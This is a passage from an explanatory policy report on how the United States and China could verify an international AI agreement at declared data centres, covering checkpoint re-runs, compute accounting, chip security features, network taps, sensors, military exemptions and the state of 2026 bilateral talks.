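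Case-by-case licensing can also allow harmless projects under a country-wide control. The customer has to show that its work is harmless, whereas under a use-based rule the government has to show that it isn't. BIS could approve a Chinese hospital's project, require the operator to keep usage records, and withdraw the licence if the records stopped matching the application. This would work only if BIS had enough staff to read the records, and a well-prepared military buyer could still submit an application that looked like the hospital's.

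## Verifying use at declared data centres under an international agreement

A state may accept technical checks that an ordinary cloud customer would refuse, if its rival accepts them too. If the United States and China agreed to stop training above some limit, or to test every powerful model before wide release, each would want evidence from inside the other's data centres. But neither would hand over its models, data or code.

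Two reports try to solve this problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check compliance. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and had not yet gone through formal peer review. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out a scheme built around a data centre that both states trust.

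### What inspectors have to establish

Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. They break the problem into four claims:

- The declared work took place as described.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared sites did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no large undeclared sites.

A state that wanted to cheat would look for the claim that inspectors check worst, so three excellent checks can't make up for a poor fourth. The last claim depends on the searches and chip accounts described earlier. Inspectors can check the other three at declared sites, in roughly this order:

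1. Each state declares its large AI sites, the chips in them and what the chips do.
2. Inspectors confirm the inventory.
3. Devices at the site record how the chips are working.
4. Inspectors choose samples of the declared work and re-run them in a facility that both sides trust.
5. If the records don't match, inspectors ask for an explanation, interview staff or visit the site.

The declaration covers model weights, training data and code, but the state doesn't have to reveal them at this stage. It can instead hand over a cryptographic commitment, which is a short string computed from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file's contents, but even a tiny change to the file changes the string, so the state can't rewrite its records undetected after learning which ones the inspectors want to see.

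To confirm the inventory, inspectors can check a random sample of chips, as they would for export controls. They also need to look for equipment that isn't on the plans. Baker and colleagues suggest visiting during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and checking later for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it can't provide continuous monitoring.

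### Re-running declared work

During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, known as checkpoints. Inspectors can pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier one, and check whether the result matches the later one. For inference, they can check that the declared model gives the recorded answers to a random sample of prompts. The same approach works for some non-AI jobs, such as physics simulations.

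By the sampling formula used earlier for missing chips, if 5% of the segments between checkpoints are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Suppose the declared run is as large as Grok 4's, and the developer has saved enough checkpoints to divide it into 1,000 segments. Re-running 60 of them would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. With 10,000 segments, about 1,000 H100s would be enough, though the developer would have to store more copies of the model.

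The results won't match exactly, because AI chips can produce slightly different outputs each time they run the same calculation. Baker and colleagues say that in some training experiments this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

Fake records are a harder problem. A state could join pieces of two different runs and present them as one. If only one segment in 10,000 contains a false join, checking 60 segments has a 0.6% chance of finding it. Researchers have proposed tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment, such as checking that the model has memorised the data it was just trained on. A state could also write "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data. Random starting weights and a random order of training data make many fakes much harder to prepare. But random ordering doesn't work when a model generates its own training data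 as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. Researchers had tested these defences only in limited experiments when Baker and colleagues wrote, so a new kind of fake might get past them.

The re-run has to happen somewhere that neither side can steal from or tamper with. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" in which the inspecting state supplies and operates the computers, so it has reason to believe the results, and the inspected state controls the building around them. The inspected state searches people as they leave, blocks radio signals, and limits what information leaves, ideally to a verdict such as "pass" or "fail". It doesn't have to give the inspectors a copy of the model.

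The same cluster could test whether declared models follow the rules. As a small precedent, the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. However, the value of a pass depends on the quality of the test, and existing tests for dangerous capabilities are limited.

Inspectors may also distrust the chips, because a hidden flaw could falsify the result if they re-run Chinese work on Chinese chips. They could imitate the chips on other hardware, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip itself, so it would be practical only for tiny samples. Alternatively, the inspected state could convert its code to run on the inspectors' chips. The problem may grow if China relies more on its own chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump,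 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s as it tries to develop its own chips.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar methods that could check all four claims without help from the others.

| Layer | What it detects | What it depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
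| Security features in chips | Work that doesn't match the chip's own signed record | Chips that a hostile state can't hack | Basic versions exist, full records are only proposed |
| Network taps | Traffic that the declared work doesn't explain | Readable data and access to the chips' connections | Proposed |
| Physical sensors | Unexplained power use or activity | Re-running, a trusted cluster and tamper-evident sensors | Prototype on one chip |
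| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know and will report | Staff who know enough and feel safe | Exist in other fields |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Accomplices who lie badly | Exist in other fields |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Exists |

Chips with secure boot run only approved basic software, and confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all released or announced versions of the latter. A chip with these features could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. This would give inspectors the most direct evidence, but Baker and colleagues think current security features probably won't withstand attacks by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable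 technologies, and engineers often can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture.

Network taps don't rely on the security of the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record a timestamped commitment to all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The state would later have to show that its declared work corresponds to that traffic. A secret training run needs to bring data in and send a finished model out, so it should produce traffic that the declared work can't explain, unless someone carries the files by hand. The paper doesn't address whether the declared work was allowed. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers might have to redesign the connections, which are often proprietary or packaged with the chips.

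Sensors measure physical signs of chip use, such as electric current. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and non-AI work, including training episodes hidden inside declared inference. The test is realistic because an operator with many users could hide a training run this way. But a single chip fitted with sensors is far simpler to study than a busy data centre.

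The other three layers rely on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a large secret project could have many potential witnesses. Since a state could block its staff's messages, Baker and colleagues suggest that many employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors secure, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. During the visit, employees could check parts of the declaration against what they know. These methods need little new technology, but they would weaken if AI took over much of the engineering and projects needed fewer people.

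Calling the six layers "largely independent" seems optimistic. A state can weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all at once by giving a secret project to a few loyal people. Taps and sensors may depend on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data. Still, the technical and human layers help each other, because an operator would need accomplices to tamper with thousands of sensors, and any accomplice could talk.

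### The Oxford Martin scheme

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions. In their scenario, developers can divide training among small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover secret military work. Their scheme has four steps:

1. Verified equipment in the inspected state's data centre makes commitments to the code, data and models as the chips use them.
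2. The state sends the real files to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
3. Computers there check that the files match the commitments.
4. They run the agreed tests and release only the results. Inspectors can keep some test questions secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

The scheme has two versions, which differ only in the first step. One uses the confidential-computing features in existing chips, while the other puts new devices into the network equipment.

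| Part | What it detects | What it depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Files that differ from what the chips used | Chips that resist very skilled hackers | Exists on some leading chips |
| Network devices | Traffic that differs from the declared work | Inspectors checking all the network hardware | Proposed, using mature technology |
| Neutral data centre | Altered files and broken rules | Both states trusting the building, computers and software | Proposed |
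| Hardware inspection and monitoring | Tampering and unapproved equipment | Regular access | Basic methods exist, the full system is proposed |

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They estimate that states might design, build and deploy verification devices outside the chips in as little as several months, though this is a best case for the devices alone, not the whole scheme. New security features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing.

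The two reports differ over what is ready. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing would allow a quick start because some chips already have it, though they also call for research on how well it resists sophisticated attacks. Baker and colleagues are more worried that a state could break it. A state inspecting a rival should probably take the more cautious view, since the rival would have physical control of the chips and years to look for a flaw. If both versions ran together, as Harack and colleagues suggest, breaking one chip design would not defeat the whole system.

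### A worked compute account

Re-running shows whether declared work is genuine, but it can't reveal a job that the state left out. Compute accounting looks for the gap:

unexplained computing = chips × peak speed × hours × utilisation − declared jobs

Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s and the treaty bans unapproved training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Running continuously at peak 16-bit speed, the chips could perform 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. The state declares that it used 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for an approved training run and 0.7 × 10²⁶ for inference, or 2.7 × 10²⁶ in total. Sample re-runs support both figures.

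| Average utilisation | Total computing (FLOP) | Unexplained (FLOP) | Room for a forbidden run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | About 0 | No |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The answer depends almost entirely on utilisation. According to Baker and colleagues, this can range from below 1% to around 90%. In this example, each percentage point corresponds to 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost twice the computation used for DeepSeek-R1.

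Inspectors should assume the highest utilisation a skilled operator could reach, because a state could run its declared jobs efficiently and use the time saved for something else. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches around 50% utilisation. But an honest operator that managed only 35% would then seem to be hiding a forbidden run.

Power meters can narrow the gap by showing when chips were idle. Suppose the meters show that chips were active for 85% of the site's 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, or 184 million. At 50% utilisation, the declared jobs need 152 million. The other 32 million could provide about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 bits, too little for a forbidden run. At 8 bits, the chips are twice as fast and could reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the limit. The inspectors would then need sensor or network records for those hours to find out what the chips were doing.

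If the treaty limit were 10²⁵ FLOP instead, even the 16-bit figure would leave room for five forbidden runs. Compute accounts are therefore much more useful for enforcing high limits than low ones. Inspectors also have to add up the remainders from all of a state's sites, since ten sites with remainders of 10²⁵ FLOP each could jointly carry out one run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

A state could also overstate how much computing its declared jobs used, for example by listing the same job twice or submitting code full of calculations that the chips never performed. Inspectors can search for near-duplicate jobs, but Baker and colleagues consider padded code harder to detect.

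### When the numbers don't match

Inefficient software or a faulty meter could also cause an unexplained remainder, so a remainder alone isn't proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then running a focused investigation. If doubts remain, inspectors could demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary pause at the site, or seek partial penalties. In the example, they might ask for the logs of the 32 million unexplained chip-hours and re-run some of the jobs in them. They could also separately interview the engineers who scheduled those jobs and compare their answers.

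Refusing to cooperate could itself count as a breach, as it can in nuclear inspections. It might still be unclear who is responsible, since a company could break the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations they find. If a government or company then failed to report a violation it should have noticed, that would suggest it was involved.

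The toughest inspections aren't yet practical, so an early agreement would have to accept less certainty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Miles Brundage and colleagues' four-level scheme for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, and Brundage's team calls it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

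### Military sites that stay closed

Armed forces are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into their data centres. Their refusal would be weak evidence of cheating, because they have many lawful secrets to protect. But if the treaty exempted every military site, a state could carry out a forbidden training run in one.

Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built inside containers. Inspectors could examine a container and install monitoring equipment before the military moved it to an undisclosed place. This would keep the location secret while still giving the other side some evidence about the chips. The proposal is only a research idea so far. The equipment would have to send its records without revealing where it was, and inspectors would need some way to check for tampering later, perhaps by having the military bring back a randomly chosen container from time to time.

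States could take an easier step now by building AI data centres away from weapons and other sensitive equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend. Inspectors could then enter the data centres without seeing that equipment. This would help with ordinary military computing, such as logistics, but not with a system that has to be inside a command bunker.

Another option is to exempt a fixed number of chips rather than whole sites. The quota would have to be small. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 exempt H100s could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching that limit with 1,000 chips would take about eight years. Inspectors would also need good enough chip records to know that the military had no more than its quota.

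Even declaring a military site's location might help an enemy target it. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite the same danger. That is a good precedent, though the damage Iranian drones did to Amazon's Gulf sites may make governments less willing to disclose locations.

Rules for weapons that carry their own AI are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of detailed rules as "very limited" now and "limited" even after five years of serious work. A drone moves, and its software is what its owner least wants a rival to examine.

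### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China have begun talking about AI risks, but officials' public statements describe no plan for inspecting data centres. The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next exchange on AI's risks and benefits was due by November.

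Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a Chinese state media report that Xi urged both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise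 of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

These reports describe the leaders' meeting but mention no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place in any other form. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The promise about military decisions would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell from a data centre whether a commander considered an AI system's advice or just approved it. Sharing test methods would be more useful for a future agreement, because inspectors can't judge whether a model breaks the rules until both states accept the test. The incident channel could help too, but each government would still decide what to report.

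### Secrecy, cost and political will

Verification equipment could be used for spying, since a network tap sits where a spy would want to put one. Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices with open designs, which both states could scan and take apart at random. The inspected state would also control everything the devices sent out. These precautions seem workable for a power meter but much less certain to work for a tap that reads the traffic between chips. Human investigators create another risk, since each follow-up question can reveal a little more about a model. An early agreement could reduce both risks by relying on power meters and visits, but verification would then be less certain.

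Neither report gives a total cost. As an illustration, Baker and colleagues calculate that if 4 million H100s had to be replaced because they were insecure, it would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. At the earlier estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the same money would build about 2.4 gigawatts of AI capacity. Adding devices to existing chips should be much cheaper, but one device per chip would still mean making and installing millions of them. If inspectors accepted one sensor per 72-chip rack, the 100,000-chip site in the example would need only about 1,400 sensors, though the measurements would be less precise. Harack and colleagues say the cost of their network version at full scale is still unknown.

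Little has been spent on this research. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of verification devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally. States that wanted better estimates could pay for working prototypes, and for experts to attack them, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier data centre.

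Lack of political will is the hardest objection to answer. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or restrain AI, though he accepted that it carried some risks and needed careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Harack and colleagues concede that without political will most AI computing will remain unverifiable.

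Baker and colleagues reply that better verification can make agreements possible. For example, new ways of checking missiles helped bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They add that shocks such as the Cuban Missile Crisis have pushed rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. Both points are persuasive reasons to prepare, but neither shows that a treaty is likely. Leaders may react to a crisis within weeks, while the technical systems for verification could take years to develop.

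The two governments could start with a pilot at one ordinary commercial site in each country. The pilot wouldn't require either government to accept a limit on AI, and it would give them real figures for cost, false alarms and leaked information. They could use older chips and openly published models, so that even a complete security failure would reveal very little.
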